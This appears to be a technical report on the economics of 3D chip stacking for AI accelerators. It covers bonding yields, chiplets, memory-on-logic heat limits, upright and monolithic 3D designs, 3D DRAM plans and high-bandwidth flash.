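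| Yield of each bond | 4 bonds | 8 bonds | 12 bonds | 16 bonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 92% | 85% | 78% | 72% |
| 99% | 96% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 98.4% |

If each die costs $10 and each bond $1, 16 dies and their bonds cost $176. At 99% yield per bond, that comes to $207 per working stack. Two working stacks of eight would provide the same capacity for $191, not counting the second base die. Yoon and colleagues, most of whom work at SK hynix, note that an HBM4 stack of only four dies already has the full bandwidth. More dies add only capacity, so a buyer who mainly needs bandwidth gains little by paying for a taller stack.

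Testing the partial stack after every bond reduces waste, because a failure at the fifth die then ruins five dies instead of sixteen. If 99% of bonds succeed, a manufacturer that tests only at the end uses 18.8 dies for each working stack of 16, while one that tests after each bond uses 17.4. *CATCH* (Graening, Talukdar and colleagues, 2025) modelled 16 processor dies and similarly found that stacking them with a test at each step wasted less than placing them all side by side on an interposer and testing at the end. A manufacturer that melts all the joints at once, as SK hynix does, can't test between bonds.

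The order of assembly matters too. *NoP Generator* (2026) gives the cost that each step adds:

added cost = a + (1 ÷ y − 1) × (V + a)

Here a is the cost of the bonding itself, y is its yield, and V is the value of the parts being bonded. A $5 bond with a 99% yield adds $6 to the cost when the parts are worth $100, and $43 when they are worth $3,800, like the dies and memory of a B200. Manufacturers therefore have good reason to do the riskiest bonding first, when a failure wastes less money.

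The yield of hybrid bonding also depends on the bonded area. Graening and colleagues estimate the chance that no particle spoils the bond as 1 ÷ (1 + particles per square centimetre × area). With one particle per 10 square centimetres, the baseline in Chen and Gupta's model, this gives 91% for a die of one square centimetre and 56% for an AI processor die of eight square centimetres. Surfaces with a tenth as many particles would raise the yield for the larger die to 93%. AMD's cache dies are much smaller than AI processors, so success with them doesn't show that hybrid bonding would be equally cheap for an AI chip.

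Machine time seems to add less to the cost of an HBM stack than failed bonds do. Tom's Hardware reports that SK hynix ordered a hybrid bonding line for about $15 million. If the line lasts five years and runs 80% of the time, it costs about $430 an hour. At one die every ten seconds, that is $1.20 per die, or $19 for a stack of 16. Such a stack holds 48 gigabytes and would sell for more than $1,000 at the prices TrendForce expects in 2027. A drop in bond yield from 99% to 98% would raise the cost of the stack by 18%. This rough estimate leaves out staff, materials and polishing.

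### Splitting large dies

Splitting a design into small dies, often called chiplets, and then stacking them or placing them side by side raises the yield, although the silicon itself is no cheaper. At one defect per 10 square centimetres, splitting an eight-square-centimetre design into eight equal dies would raise the yield from 45% to 90% and halve the cost of working silicon.

Joining the pieces uses up part of this saving. Feng and Ma (2022) tested the cost model from *Chiplet Actuary* on AMD's multi-die processors and found that splitting the chip saved up to half the cost of the dies. But packaging made up 30% of the total cost of the 16-core version. The dies also need circuits to communicate with each other, which Feng and Ma assume take up 10% of each die.

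According to one cost analysis, splitting a chip into smaller dies saves money once defects cost more than packaging, which happens with large dies on new processes. At 5 nanometres, defects account for more than half the manufacturing cost of an 800-square-millimetre die. On an older 14-nanometre process, splitting can save up to 35% through better yield, but a 2.5D package accounts for more than half of the total cost. Each different die also needs its own design work and photomasks, so a single 5-nanometre product has to sell about two million units before splitting saves money.

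The studies differ on how many pieces are best. Feng and Ma recommend two or three, because going from three to five saves less than another 10% of the cost of defects. Graening and colleagues find that nine dies minimise the cost of an 800-square-millimetre design at 3 nanometres. They assume one defect per two square centimetres, about four times the density Feng and Ma used for AMD's processors. Hardly any large dies work at that density, which makes splitting look very attractive. For a mature process with fewer defects, two or three pieces is more plausible.

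Further splitting the processor dies in Nvidia's B200 might save little. Epoch AI estimates that the chip's two processor dies cost about $900 at a yield of 60%. If Nvidia split them into smaller dies with a 90% yield, they would cost $600, a saving of $300 on a chip that costs $6,400 to make. But more dies need more bonds, which could lower the yield of the finished package. If that yield fell from 80% to 75%, Nvidia would lose another $317 worth of dies and memory per working chip, which would cancel the saving.

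### Mixing old and new processes

A stack can also combine dies from different processes, so that the expensive silicon holds only the circuits that benefit from it. Graening and colleagues put the price of a square millimetre of silicon at 29 cents on a 3-nanometre process, 13 cents at 7 nanometres and 6 cents at 12. Cache is well suited to an older process because SRAM has almost stopped shrinking. So are the circuits that send signals off the chip, which hardly shrink at all. In Intel's Clearwater Forest, processor cores made on the company's newest process sit on base dies made on an older one.

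Jia, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Tri-Stack-PIM*, calculated the saving for a proposed AI chip with DRAM on top. They moved 51 square millimetres of communication circuits from a 7-nanometre die to an additional 45-nanometre die in the middle of the stack. In their model, a 7-nanometre wafer costs $9,346 and a 45-nanometre wafer costs $2,000, so those circuits cost about $6.70 on the newer process and $1.40 on the older one. The move saves money only if the extra bonding step costs less than the difference of roughly $5.

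Lowering the bonding yield from 99% to 90% changed the total cost by less than 4% in this model. The effect would be larger for an expensive chip, because each failed bond destroys far more value. The model also leaves out the DRAM die because both designs need one, although a failed bond could ruin that die too. Mixing processes saves more when more of the design can move to an older process. Feng and Ma found that making a shared central die on a 14-nanometre process instead of a 7-nanometre one cut the total cost of a family of chips by more than 10%, and almost halved the cost of the version that consisted only of that die.

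### Doing more work per chip

For AI, the largest potential saving from stacking comes from faster memory access. Decode is usually limited by how fast the processor can read its memory, and vertical connections can speed this up by using the whole surface of a die instead of only its edge. A stack can therefore produce cheaper tokens even if it costs more to buy.

Suppose stacking raised the price of the hypothetical $56,000 machine by 20% and doubled its memory speed. The hardware would cost $1.92 an hour instead of $1.60, and power would still cost $0.20. With 50 users, the machine would produce 14.4 million tokens an hour instead of 7.2 million, so a million tokens would cost 14.7 cents instead of 25. The machine's price could rise to about $119,000, more than twice the original, before a million tokens cost 25 cents again. A buyer would still pay more upfront.

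More connections help only if the chip uses them. Yoon and colleagues designed an AI processor from 16 HBM stacks with arithmetic units in their base dies, and modelled how fast the links between the stacks had to be. Cutting the links from 1,024 to 128 gigabytes a second slowed decode by only 2.4 to 4.2% on the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The slower links work on an ordinary package substrate, without an interposer. They estimate that the whole package would cost 38.4% less to make than AMMA, an earlier design of the same kind with faster links and more arithmetic units. Nobody has built either chip in volume, and SK hynix would profit from selling such memory. Still, the comparison suggests that designers can save a good deal of money by using dense connections only between memory and arithmetic, where decode needs them most.

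## Placing memory on top of the processor, and the heat problem

HBM sits beside the processor, so all its data must cross the edge of the processor die. DRAM on top of the processor can connect to it across the whole surface, which allows more bandwidth and takes less energy per bit. But the stack must shed its heat through a smaller area, and DRAM works less well when hot. Engineers have built test chips of this kind, but most performance figures come from simulations.

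### Connections and energy per bit

A lithography machine can print a die of up to 26 by 33 millimetres. About four HBM stacks fit along each of the two long edges, and each HBM4 stack has 2,048 data connections, so eight stacks give the processor 16,384. Memory placed on top of the die can connect across its surface, which measures 858 square millimetres. At TSMC's lower figure for hybrid bonding, about 1,500 signals per square millimetre, that surface has room for about 1.3 million connections.

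With so many connections, each one can run slowly. *A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Accelerators* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a test chip with four DRAM dies bonded to a 7-nanometre logic die. Its 262,144 data connections each carry half a gigabit a second, for a total of about 16 terabytes a second. Eight HBM4 stacks deliver about the same total with a sixteenth as many connections, each running 16 times as fast.

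Short, slow connections take less energy. Li and colleagues report that hybrid-bonded DRAM uses 0.66 to 0.88 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit, 77 to 83% less than HBM. That implies about 3.9 picojoules per bit for HBM. Moving data at the B200's 8 terabytes a second would therefore take about 250 watts with HBM and 42 to 56 watts with hybrid-bonded DRAM.

The saving for a whole chip is probably smaller. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses 13.1 picojoules per bit for the HBM of Nvidia's A100, a 2020 GPU, of which 4.6 go to the memory and its link and 8.5 to moving the data within the processor. If stacking cut only the first part by 80%, the total would fall by 28%. The paper also cites a 2020 test chip whose designers reported 0.88 picojoules for the interface between memory and logic, so the low figures may leave out the energy of reading the memory cells. AMD,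 however, showed a 17-fold gain in energy efficiency for 3D memory, according to Darth Sahara's *AMD показала 17-кратный выигрыш 3D-памяти по энергоэффективности* (2026).

The extra connections also use up space on the processor. Jia and colleagues point out that bonding pads for hundreds of memory banks would break its layout into small separate regions. The middle die in their proposed chip gathers these connections first, which leaves the processor below it in one piece. The processor also needs enough on-chip memory to hold the data in transit. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeepStack*, state the limit as

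usable bandwidth ≤ buffer size ÷ delay

If data takes 100 nanoseconds to arrive, for example, a processor needs at least 1.6 megabytes of buffer to use 16 terabytes a second.

### How the heat gets out

The cooler sits on top of the package. How much hotter the package surface gets than the coolant depends on the power and the area:

temperature difference = power ÷ (heat transfer coefficient × cooled area)

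The heat transfer coefficient measures how well the cooler removes heat. In *Thermally-Aware System-Technology Co-Optimization for AI Systems*, Ray, Karfakis and colleagues use 7,000 watts per square metre per degree for a GPU like the A100. That GPU draws 400 watts in a package of 1,500 square millimetres, so the surface is 38 degrees hotter than the coolant. Moving the memory on top of the processor would shrink the area to the processor's 826 square millimetres, and if the power stayed the same, the difference would be 69 degrees. With coolant at 45°C, the surface would reach 114°C instead of 83°C.

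The processor would be hotter still, because its heat has to cross every DRAM die on the way up. Silicon conducts heat well, so at this power a 30-micron die adds only about 0.1 degrees, but a 5-micron layer of epoxy between two dies adds 1.5. Twelve such layers would add 18 degrees, although copper joints carry some of the heat past the epoxy. Hybrid bonding needs no epoxy between the dies.

Heat affects the DRAM first. Its capacitors lose their charge faster when they are hot, so the chip has to refresh them more often, which leaves less time to deliver data. Ray and colleagues assume that the refresh rate doubles at 85°C and again at 95°C, which cuts the usable bandwidth to 91% and then 73%. The processor's transistors also leak more current when hot. In a simulation in *LaMoSys3.5D* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a rise from 65 to 105°C increased leakage by about 20% and cut usable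 bandwidth by about 10%.

Changing the order of the dies helps with the heat but makes it harder to deliver power.

| Arrangement | Path of the processor's heat | Path of the power |
|---|---|---|
| Memory beside the processor | straight up to the cooler | straight up into each die |
| Memory on top | through every DRAM die | the memory's power crosses the processor |
| Processor on top | straight up to the cooler | the processor's power crosses the memory |
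| Memory upright on top | up between the DRAM dies | the memory's power crosses the processor and enters along one edge |

Ray and colleagues found that putting the processor on top made training up to 3.7% faster than putting the memory on top. Better cooling, with a higher heat transfer coefficient, had a larger effect. It improved performance by up to 12.5% and almost removed the need to slow the chip down.

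Memory also produces heat, so more bandwidth isn't always better. Li and colleagues simulated versions of their chip with faster memory and a temperature limit of 85°C. At 32 terabytes a second, they had to cut arithmetic speed by 30% to stay within the limit. At 64 terabytes a second, the chip reached 110°C even with its clock at a tenth of the normal speed. Mo and colleagues also found that many high-bandwidth designs exceed 85°C during sustained decode.

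### imec's simulation

In December 2025, imec published a thermal study that simulated four HBM stacks, each with twelve DRAM dies, on top of a GPU and cooled from above. The GPU reached 141.7°C during AI training, compared with 69.1°C when the HBM sat beside it under the same cooling, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM-on-GPU architectures* (2025).

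Several changes brought the peak down to 70.8°C. The researchers removed the base die from the HBM, which takes one layer out of the heat's path, and merged memory stacks. They also adjusted the plain silicon that helps conduct heat out of the package, and cooled the package from both above and below. They also halved the GPU's clock speed, which lowered the peak from 120°C to below 100°C, so the other measures must account for about 50 degrees of the 71-degree drop.

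Halving the simulated GPU's clock speed slowed training by 28%. If training time had depended only on arithmetic, each step would have taken twice as long, so the GPU must have spent much of its time waiting for data.

imec says that the stacked package still outperforms the ordinary one for its size, because it has room for four GPUs instead of one or two. That helps where space is short, but it doesn't make computing cheaper. Four GPUs at half speed still contain four GPUs' worth of silicon. The comparison also gives the stacked design cooling on both sides, while the ordinary package stays just as cool with cooling on one side and the clock at full speed.

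### Why decode can use slower logic

Slowing the clock saves a lot of power, especially if the voltage falls too, and often slows decode only a little. On the hypothetical $56,000 machine with 50 users, reading the weights takes 25 milliseconds per step and the arithmetic takes 10. At half the clock speed, the arithmetic takes 20 milliseconds, still less than the reading, so the machine produces tokens as fast as before.

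Training, like prefill, processes many tokens each time it reads the weights, so arithmetic usually limits its speed, and a slower clock slows it more than it slows decode. Decode also becomes more sensitive to clock speed once the memory gets faster. If stacking cut the time to read the weights to 12.5 milliseconds, the machine would produce 4,000 tokens a second at full clock speed but only 2,500 at half speed.

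Karfakis and colleagues modelled this difference. They compared an A100, which has a 400-watt power limit, with chips of the same die size that had DRAM on top and lower power limits. The workload was DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a small mixture-of-experts model, running on eight GPUs. Their energy estimates for real A100s were within 7% of measurements on average, but they had no stacked chip to measure.

| Design | Power limit | Decode, compared with A100 | Training, compared with A100 |
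|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked DRAM, same transistors | 250 W | 1.85× | 1.17× |
| Stacked DRAM, same transistors | 200 W | 1.44× | 0.93× |
| Stacked DRAM, logic twice as fast at half the energy | 250 W | 2.06× | 1.47× |

At 250 watts, better logic adds only 11% to decode speed but 26% to training speed. In the last row, the best decode chip has 48 processor cores, fewer than half of the A100's 108, and no shared cache. The best training chip has 88 cores and keeps a quarter of the cache. Stacked DRAM alone multiplies speed per watt of the power limit by about 3.0 for decode and 1.9 for training.

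Li and colleagues have better evidence for decode, because they checked their simulator against the test chip and found errors of at most 8.6% for individual operations and 6.4% for whole inference runs. They simulated eight of these chips running four large open models. On average, decode was 2.53 times as fast as on eight Nvidia H200s and used less than a sixth of the energy per token, although each chip has a quarter of an H200's arithmetic speed. Three of the researchers work for Xi'an UniIC, a DRAM company with an interest in the result.

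Wang and colleagues propose separate chips for the two phases, one with more computing power for prefill and one with more memory for decode. In their simulation, this system produced 62% more tokens per watt than servers with A100s, though newer GPUs would narrow that lead.

### Standing the memory on edge

DRAM dies could also stand upright on the processor, like books on a shelf, so that heat escapes through the gaps between them. *Upright DRAM on Logic* (Long, Hao and colleagues, 2026) simulates a 22 by 30 millimetre processor with 108 upright dies, each 5.5 millimetres tall and connected to the processor along its bottom edge. In the simulation, water flows through 50-micron gaps between the dies.

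The table gives memory bandwidth in terabytes per second. Engineers have already demonstrated the current connections in hardware. The projected ones also rely on specifications and company roadmaps.

| Arrangement | Current connections | Projected connections | Projected, hotter processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright DRAM on the processor | 2.6 | 45.2 | 45.2 |
| Upright DRAM beside it | 4.3 | 15.8 | 15.9 |
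| HBM on the processor | no workable design | no workable design | 3.1 |
| HBM beside it | 8.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |

The first two columns require at least 256 gibibytes of memory (about 275 gigabytes). The last column requires only half as much, which makes it possible to put HBM on top of the processor. This is still much slower than HBM beside the processor, because the heat has to pass through the whole stack. The test chip that Li and colleagues describe avoids this problem by using little power, with a stated peak of 30 watts per square centimetre, compared with 90 to 120 for the processors in the table.

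With current connections, the upright design performs worse than ordinary HBM because too few contacts fit along the edge of each die. At the projected pitch of 20 microns, three rows provide 3,300 contacts. Of these, 1,934 supply power and ground, and only 654 carry data. The data contacts could deliver 64.3 terabytes a second, but power delivery limits the design to 45.2.

At that bandwidth, the memory draws 1,340 amperes at 1.1 volts. The current flows up through thin copper wires inside each die, and their resistance lowers the voltage. Long and colleagues allow a 5% drop. If the copper had about three times the resistance they assume, the bandwidth would fall to 14.8 terabytes a second and the advantage over HBM would disappear.

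Tripling the bandwidth less than tripled the output, because with faster memory, arithmetic became the limit for some of the steps. For models with 8 to 70 billion weights and a target of 12 milliseconds per token, the upright design produced 2.1 to 2.4 times as many tokens as the same processor with HBM beside it.

Energy use improved much less. The upright memory used only 2% less energy per token, because reading the cells takes the same energy in either position. The whole chip used 13 to 18% less, mostly because it finished sooner. At full bandwidth, the upright design draws 2.25 kilowatts, almost twice as much as the ordinary design. If both designs had to stay within 1.2 kilowatts, the upright one would run the largest model more slowly than ordinary HBM.

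Research groups in Korea and Japan are developing upright DRAM under the names V-Die and MOSAIC. Neither has yet proved a viable alternative to HBM, according to Uko's *Researchers turn HBM on its side to tackle AI memory’s heat wall* (2026).

### Performance per dollar

Long and colleagues cite a cost analysis of stacked accelerators, *AccelStack* (2025), but don't include prices in their comparison. Their results imply that one upright package must cost less than about twice as much as an ordinary package to save money. It produces 1.2 times as many tokens as two ordinary packages working together on the smallest model, the same number on the middle one and 0.9 times as many on the largest. Electricity makes little difference, since the two ordinary packages together draw 2.35 kilowatts.

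The upright package contains about one and a half times as much memory as an ordinary package, so its price could be less than double. But its maker has to stand 108 dies on edge and align each to within 5 microns. If 99% of the dies bonded correctly and a single failure ruined the package, only 34% of packages would work. Testing small groups of dies before final assembly would avoid much of that loss. Long and colleagues leave out the cost of testing and repair.

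Hybrid-bonded stacks have a similar problem. The test chip needs four bonds of eight square centimetres each. With one particle per 10 square centimetres and no way to repair a bad connection, the earlier yield formula gives only about 10% working stacks. A tenth as many particles would raise the yield to 74%. Spare connections could make some of the failed stacks usable, and smaller dies could also improve the yield.

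Memory capacity also affects cost. The test chip holds only 80 gigabytes, so a model with 70 gigabytes of weights leaves room for the caches of six users with 10,000 tokens of text each. The chip could generate about 200 tokens a second for each user, or 1,200 in total. A B200 could serve 74 such users at 42 tokens a second each, or 3,100 in total. Two test chips sharing the model would have room for 54 users, but their arithmetic speed would limit them to a combined total of about 3,600 tokens a second.

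The test chip therefore produces roughly as many tokens per logic die as a B200, which also has two. It uses older and cheaper 7-nanometre logic and no interposer, so a lower cost per token is plausible if the stack's yield is high. Its advantage is much clearer for a user who wants fast answers.

### Announced products

d-Matrix has presented Raptor, its second-generation inference chip for data centres, which puts the DRAM beneath the logic (Knight, *Raptor chip stacks 3D DRAM to tackle inference memory limits*, 2026). This places the logic next to the cooler, but power for the logic has to come up through the memory.

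Samsung also plans to put DRAM directly on the processor, in a product called zHBM. It is the last of three phases in its roadmap, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung reveals three-phase HBM roadmap that puts logic and compute inside memory* (2026). If zHBM depends on hybrid bonding, which Samsung may postpone, it is unlikely to arrive before 2029 or 2030. Darth Sahara reports that heat is delaying AMD's version as well. High temperatures during manufacturing and use make the DRAM perform worse.

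Stacked memory may come sooner to edge devices, which run models locally. PieceMakers, a Taiwanese memory designer backed by the DRAM maker Nanya, plans to ship DRAM bonded directly to processors in 2027. Until then, the company depends on design fees, according to Downing's *Nanya-backed Piecemakers bets edge AI devices will diverge from reliance on HBM* (2026).

Edge devices usually serve one user, so they need bandwidth more than arithmetic, and they produce less heat. Li and colleagues also simulated an edge design with one DRAM die on each 28-nanometre logic die. It stayed below 59°C with a simple heat spreader and no liquid cooling.

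The energy saving could matter more in a phone than in a data centre. A model with 8 billion weights of 4 bits each must read 32 billion bits for each token. Karfakis and colleagues give 5 picojoules per bit for LPDDR5X, a type of low-power DRAM common in phones. At 20 tokens a second, reading the weights would then take 3.2 watts, most of what a phone can use without becoming too hot to hold. At 0.66 to 0.88 picojoules per bit, it would take about half a watt, or somewhat more if those figures leave out the energy used to read the memory cells.

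## Building many layers on one wafer

A manufacturer can also build one layer of devices on top of another on the same wafer, instead of joining finished dies. Manufacturers began making flash memory, the storage in phones and solid-state drives, this way in 2013, and it became much cheaper. The processor version, called monolithic 3D integration, so far exists only as test chips, and DRAM makers are still developing theirs. The nearest prospect for AI is high-bandwidth flash, which stacks flash dies the way HBM stacks DRAM dies and could reach volume production in 2028.

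### How 3D flash lowered the cost of a bit

A flash cell is a transistor with an extra film that traps electric charge. The trapped charge changes the voltage at which the transistor turns on, which tells the chip what the cell holds, and it stays in place for years without power. Makers used to shrink flat cells to fit more on a wafer, until each held so few electrons that losing a handful caused errors. They then turned the cells on their side and stacked them:

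1. The manufacturer covers the whole wafer with alternating films of two materials, usually silicon oxide and silicon nitride. Each pair of films will become one layer of cells.
2. It prints a pattern of holes once and etches them through all the films.
3. It lines each hole with the charge-trapping film and a thin tube of silicon, which serves as the channel for every transistor in that hole.
4. It cuts slits into the stack, dissolves the nitride through them and fills the gaps with metal. Each sheet of metal is the gate for all the cells at its height.
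5. It cuts the edge of the stack into a staircase, so that a separate wire can reach each sheet.

One hole through 200 layers makes 200 cells. The expensive printing and etching therefore cost little more for a tall stack than for a short one, and only the films add up:

cost per layer of cells = (shared cost ÷ number of layers) + cost of depositing one layer

Suppose the shared steps cost $2,000 per wafer and each layer adds $10.

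| Layers | Cost of the wafer | Cost per layer of cells |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | $2,240 | $93 |
| 100 | $3,000 | $30 |
| 300 | $5,000 | $17 |
| 600 | $8,000 | $13 |

Most of the saving comes from the first layers. Going from 24 to 100 layers cuts the cost of a bit by two-thirds, but going from 300 to 600 cuts it by only a fifth. Real stacks save somewhat less, because the holes etched through them narrow toward the bottom. A hundred layers are about 5 microns thick and the holes are about a tenth of a micron wide, so makers build the tallest stacks in two or three sections and etch each one separately.

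Samsung started with 24 layers in 2013. The industry reached 64 in 2017, 128 in 2019, 232 in 2022 and 321 in 2024, and *SK hynix, Sandisk unveil standards for high-bandwidth flash memory* (Nam, 2026) mentions a wafer with 375. Prices fell by about 23% a year between 2013 and mid-2023, from $650 for Samsung's one-terabyte 840 EVO drive, or 65 cents a gigabyte, to about $50 for comparable drives. Oversupply in 2023 exaggerates the fall, and some of the cheaper drives store four bits per cell instead of three. Flash capacity still doubles every three years, according to Ma and Patterson, while DRAM capacity is growing more slowly than it used to.

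### Why processors cannot copy flash

Flash cells are all alike, so one pattern of holes works for every layer. The transistors in a processor form a different circuit in each layer, so each layer needs its own masks, exposures and etching. The layers share only the wafer, the package and some of the wiring.

Suppose a flat wafer costs $20,000, of which $12,000 goes to making the transistors and their nearest wires. A wafer with two such layers would cost $32,000, or $16,000 per layer, a saving of 20%. Each layer would still cost at least $12,000, however many were added. And if the harder process ruined one in five of the chips that would have worked on a flat wafer, the cost per layer of working chips would rise back to $20,000.

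Heat makes the process harder. Growing good silicon crystals and making fast transistors in them takes about 1,000°C, but the wiring of a finished layer can withstand only about 400°C, according to *A new way to build chips* (O'Boyle, 2026), the University of Illinois's account of research there. The stacked transistor pair called CFET avoids this problem because both transistors are made before the wiring, but it stacks only two transistors. 3D flash is less affected because its cells can use lower-quality polycrystalline silicon. Its makers can also put the control circuits on a second wafer and bond the two together, as Sandisk does.

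Most researchers have therefore tried other materials for the upper layers. In *Three-dimensional integration of two-dimensional field-effect transistors*, Saptarshi Das and colleagues used molybdenum disulfide, a semiconductor that forms sheets a few atoms thick, to build two layers with more than 10,000 transistors each. When they built three layers, each had about 500. Engineers at MIT have grown crystalline semiconductors directly on top of one another, without a wafer between them, at temperatures low enough not to damage the circuits below. According to O'Boyle, transistors made from such materials all perform worse or less reliably than ordinary silicon ones.

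Building many layers on one wafer is attractive because it allows denser connections between them. O'Boyle estimates that the vertical connections between monolithic layers can be 10 to 100 times as dense as TSVs allow, because the manufacturer prints each layer in line with the one below instead of aligning two finished pieces. As with stacks of finished dies, most of the saving would have to come from faster access to memory.

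### The SkyWater chip

SkyWater Technology, an American contract manufacturer, made the most advanced example for researchers at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, the University of Pennsylvania and MIT. Penn Engineering's *Scientists and U.S. Foundry Achieve 3D Chip Breakthrough to Accelerate AI* (2025) calls it the first monolithic 3D chip from a commercial factory to show a clear performance gain.

The bottom layer is ordinary silicon, made on SkyWater's 90- and 130-nanometre processes. Above it, among the wires, the manufacturer added carbon nanotube transistors and resistive memory, which stores a bit as the high or low resistance of a thin film. No step after the silicon layer exceeded 415°C, according to the conference abstract that Carnegie Mellon University (2025) published.

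Every cell of resistive memory needs a transistor to connect it when the chip reads it. In a flat design, these transistors sit in the silicon and fill the space under the memory. The nanotube transistors do the same job in a layer above the silicon, which frees that space for sense amplifiers, the circuits that detect what a cell holds. With more sense amplifiers, the chip can read more cells at once.

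The 3D chip reads four times as much data per second and does four times as much computing as the comparison chip, which has the same area and delay and also combines silicon with resistive memory. This is the only published gain that comes from hardware.

| Gain over a flat design | What improves | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | memory bandwidth and computing speed | tests of the chip |
| over 5× | energy-delay product, with the same area and memory capacity | projection in a 2024 thesis |
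| up to 12× | performance on AI models, including a version of Llama | simulation of taller chips |
| 100× to 1,000× | energy-delay product | the researchers' hopes for later designs |

Yu's 2024 thesis, *Lab-to-Fab Monolithic 3D Integrated Carbon Nanotube Transistors*, describes how the nanotube process moved from a laboratory to SkyWater. Yu tested the new memory against the conventional kind on the same wafers and found that the two had similar speed, energy use and durability. That makes the fourfold gain more credible, because the flat baseline was not made with an older or worse process.

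The energy-delay product is the energy a task takes multiplied by the time it takes:

energy-delay product = energy per task × time per task

Multiplying energy by time makes gains look large. If a chip needs a tenth of the energy and a tenth of the time, the product is 100 times better, but the electricity bill per task falls only tenfold. A 1,000-fold gain could mean about 32 times less energy and 32 times less time. On the hypothetical $56,000 machine, power accounts for $0.20 of the $1.80 an hour, so a tenfold cut in energy alone would lower the cost of a token by 10%. The gain in speed would matter far more, if the chip didn't cost much more to make.

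Nobody has published what the SkyWater chip costs. It also competes with a flat chip made on the same 90-nanometre process, which was the leading node in about 2004. A current GPU fits roughly a hundred times as many transistors into the same area. The method would have to work on a modern process to affect AI costs, and none of the nodes TSMC has announced up to 2029 includes it. A new node usually takes five to seven years, so a project that began today would deliver in 2031 at the earliest.

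### Silicon membranes at Illinois

In May 2026, Qing Cao's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign published a method in *Nature* that uses ordinary crystalline silicon in every layer. *New 3D silicon chip stacks circuits on top of each other* (McEachran, July 2026) describes the three-layer chip from the same work.

The group does the hot steps in advance, on a different wafer. It peels a membrane of silicon at most 10 nanometres thick from this donor wafer and presses it onto the finished circuits with a roller. Bonding requires no more than 200°C. The membrane is thin enough to bend to the shape of the surface below, which avoids the gaps that form when two stiff wafers meet.

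The transistors also had to change, because a normal transistor has regions with different added impurities, and creating those regions takes more than 600°C. Cao's group used junctionless transistors, in which the whole membrane has the same high concentration of impurities, added before it touches the circuits. The gate could not switch off a thick layer of this silicon, but it can switch off a layer 10 nanometres thick.

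O'Boyle reports three layers of 625 transistors each, with 98 to 100% of the transistors working. They carried about as much current as standard silicon transistors and at least three to four times as much as earlier monolithic devices made from other materials. The group also made logic circuits and an SRAM cell with its six transistors spread over the three layers. *Silicon goes vertical with rollable transistor layers* (van Gerven, 2026) says such circuits take up as little as a third of the area of flat ones. Using three times as many layers to fit a circuit in a third of the area doesn't make each transistor cheaper, but it could allow SRAM to shrink again.

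A yield of 98% is very good for a university cleanroom but far too low for a commercial product. If 2% of transistors fail, about one SRAM cell in nine contains a faulty one. For a circuit of just a million transistors to have a 90% chance of working, no more than about one transistor in ten million can fail. Testing 1,875 transistors is not enough to tell whether a process is close to that rate. Nield (2026) notes in *New '3D' Computer Chips Could Extend Moore's Law, Study Shows* that the circuits also need higher voltages than normal. This offsets part of the energy saving.

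The Illinois method is the more promising of the two for fast logic because it keeps the material the whole industry knows how to use. But it is further from production: SkyWater's process already runs in a factory, while Cao's group is still preparing to move its own into one. TSMC, Intel and IBM are partners of the research centre behind Cao's work.

### 3D DRAM

Like flash, DRAM is made of identical cells, so it looks like a better candidate for building in many layers. But each DRAM cell needs a capacitor as well as a transistor, and the capacitor has to be large enough to hold a readable charge. In today's DRAM the capacitor is a tall, thin column, which takes up little of the wafer's surface but leaves no room for another cell above it.

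To stack cells, a manufacturer has to lay each capacitor on its side, where it takes up much more area. If a horizontal cell took up 20 times the area of an upright one, a stack would need 20 layers to match the capacity of a flat chip and 60 to triple it. Charge already leaks out of a DRAM cell within a fraction of a second, and it would leak faster through a transistor made of the polycrystalline silicon that flash uses. Makers therefore want single-crystal silicon in every layer, and they usually plan to alternate it with silicon-germanium as they grow the stack, then etch the silicon-germanium away. The atoms in the two crystals are spaced slightly differently, so strain builds up as the stack grows and can cause defects.

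Some DRAM makers plan an intermediate step called 4F², which keeps a single layer of cells but fits up to 50% more of them into the same area. Each cell now covers 6F², where F is the width of the finest lines on the chip. Standing the cell's transistor upright beneath its capacitor reduces this to 4F².

| Maker | Plan | Date |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT (China) | samples of DDR5 with 4F² cells | end of 2026 |
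| Micron | next generation of DRAM, without 4F² | volume production in the second half of 2027 |
| Samsung | 4F² DRAM | volume production around 2028 |
| SK hynix | 3D DRAM with cells and control circuits made separately | in development |

The first three dates come from EconoTimes' *Samsung and CXMT Advance 4F² DRAM as Micron Develops 3D Options*. Bits&Chips, the Dutch magazine that van Gerven writes for, reported in October that Micron had ruled out 4F² and would keep shrinking its current cells until it moves to 3D. Micron also plans to use wafer bonding and High-NA EUV for its next generation of DRAM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron plans to use wafer bonding and High-NA EUV for next-gen DRAM*.

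SK hynix's approach resembles what flash makers already do. Wang (2026), in *SK Hynix pushes deeper into logic for next-generation 3D DRAM*, describes a design that could let the company make the memory cells and their control circuits with different manufacturing processes, each suited to its purpose. The company would then not have to protect delicate logic while making the cells.

The table gives no date for DRAM with many layers of cells. Samsung expects even the intermediate step only around 2028, so volume production of many-layer DRAM is unlikely before the early 2030s. If it works, it could lower the cost of AI more than any stacked processor, because memory is the largest part of an AI chip's cost. As with flash, the first generations may save little because they have too few layers to make up for the larger cells.

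### High-bandwidth flash

High-bandwidth flash (HBF) uses memory that is already cheap and makes it faster. Manufacturers stack 8 or 16 flash dies near the processor, as in HBM. Each die itself contains many layers of cells.

A single flash read takes a microsecond or more, so reading data quickly requires many reads at once. Son, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference*, assume that each die has 25 planes, sections that can be read independently. A stack of 16 dies then has 400 planes. If each plane delivers a 4,096-byte page every microsecond, the stack reads 1.6 terabytes a second. Ma and Patterson compare such a stack with one of HBM4.

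| | HBF stack | HBM4 stack |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 512 GB | 48 GB |
| Read bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s |
| Power | up to 80 W | 40 W |
| Delay before data arrives | thousands of nanoseconds | 10–100 nanoseconds |
| Smallest read | 4,096 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Rewriting | limited | practically unlimited |

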